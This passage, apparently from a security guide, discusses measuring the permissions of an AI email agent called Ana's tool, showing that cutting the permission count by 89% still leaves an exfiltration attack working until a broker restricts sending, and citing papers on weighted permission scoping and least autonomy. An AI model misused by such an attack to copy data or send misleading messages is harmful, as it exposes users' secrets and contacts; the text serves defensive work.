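Adding unlike things together is crude, but it shows that a large reduction in the total doesn't necessarily stop the attack. The first three controls reduce the total from 27 to 3, or by 89%, and the attack still works. The broker reduces it only from 3 to 2, but it stops the copying. Its main effect is to replace "send to anyone" with "send to Ana's contacts", which doesn't change the total because each counts as one function.

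The 89% still matters because it represents the SSH keys, start-up files and stored mail that the attacker could have used next. But a team that reported only that figure could easily believe it had dealt with the danger of its email tool.

Weights help with this. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) gives 15 workplace permissions weights from 1 to 3, totalling 31, and measures how much of that total a control removes. An engineer could weight Ana's list the same way, counting "send to anyone" as far more serious than "read statistics". The exact weights probably don't matter much. Sharma and colleagues tried five other sets, and the ranking of defences changed most when every action counted equally, and less when more harmful actions kept higher weights.

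The counts also cover only what the tool can reach directly. A stolen SSH key may open a server that holds a hundred more secrets. *SoK* (2025) describes methods that map permissions as a network and count every resource an attacker could reach by following the connections. This gives a more realistic "before" figure but requires mapping the company's systems first. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) extends the idea to permissions spread across several agents. Its method flags combinations that deserve a review but doesn't show that an attack would work.

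For a single tool, it is probably enough to record the three counts and one sentence on the worst thing the tool can still do. After Ana introduces the send-only key, her sentence would be "It can send any message it handles to anyone." After she introduces the broker, it would be "It can send a false or misleading message to one of my contacts."
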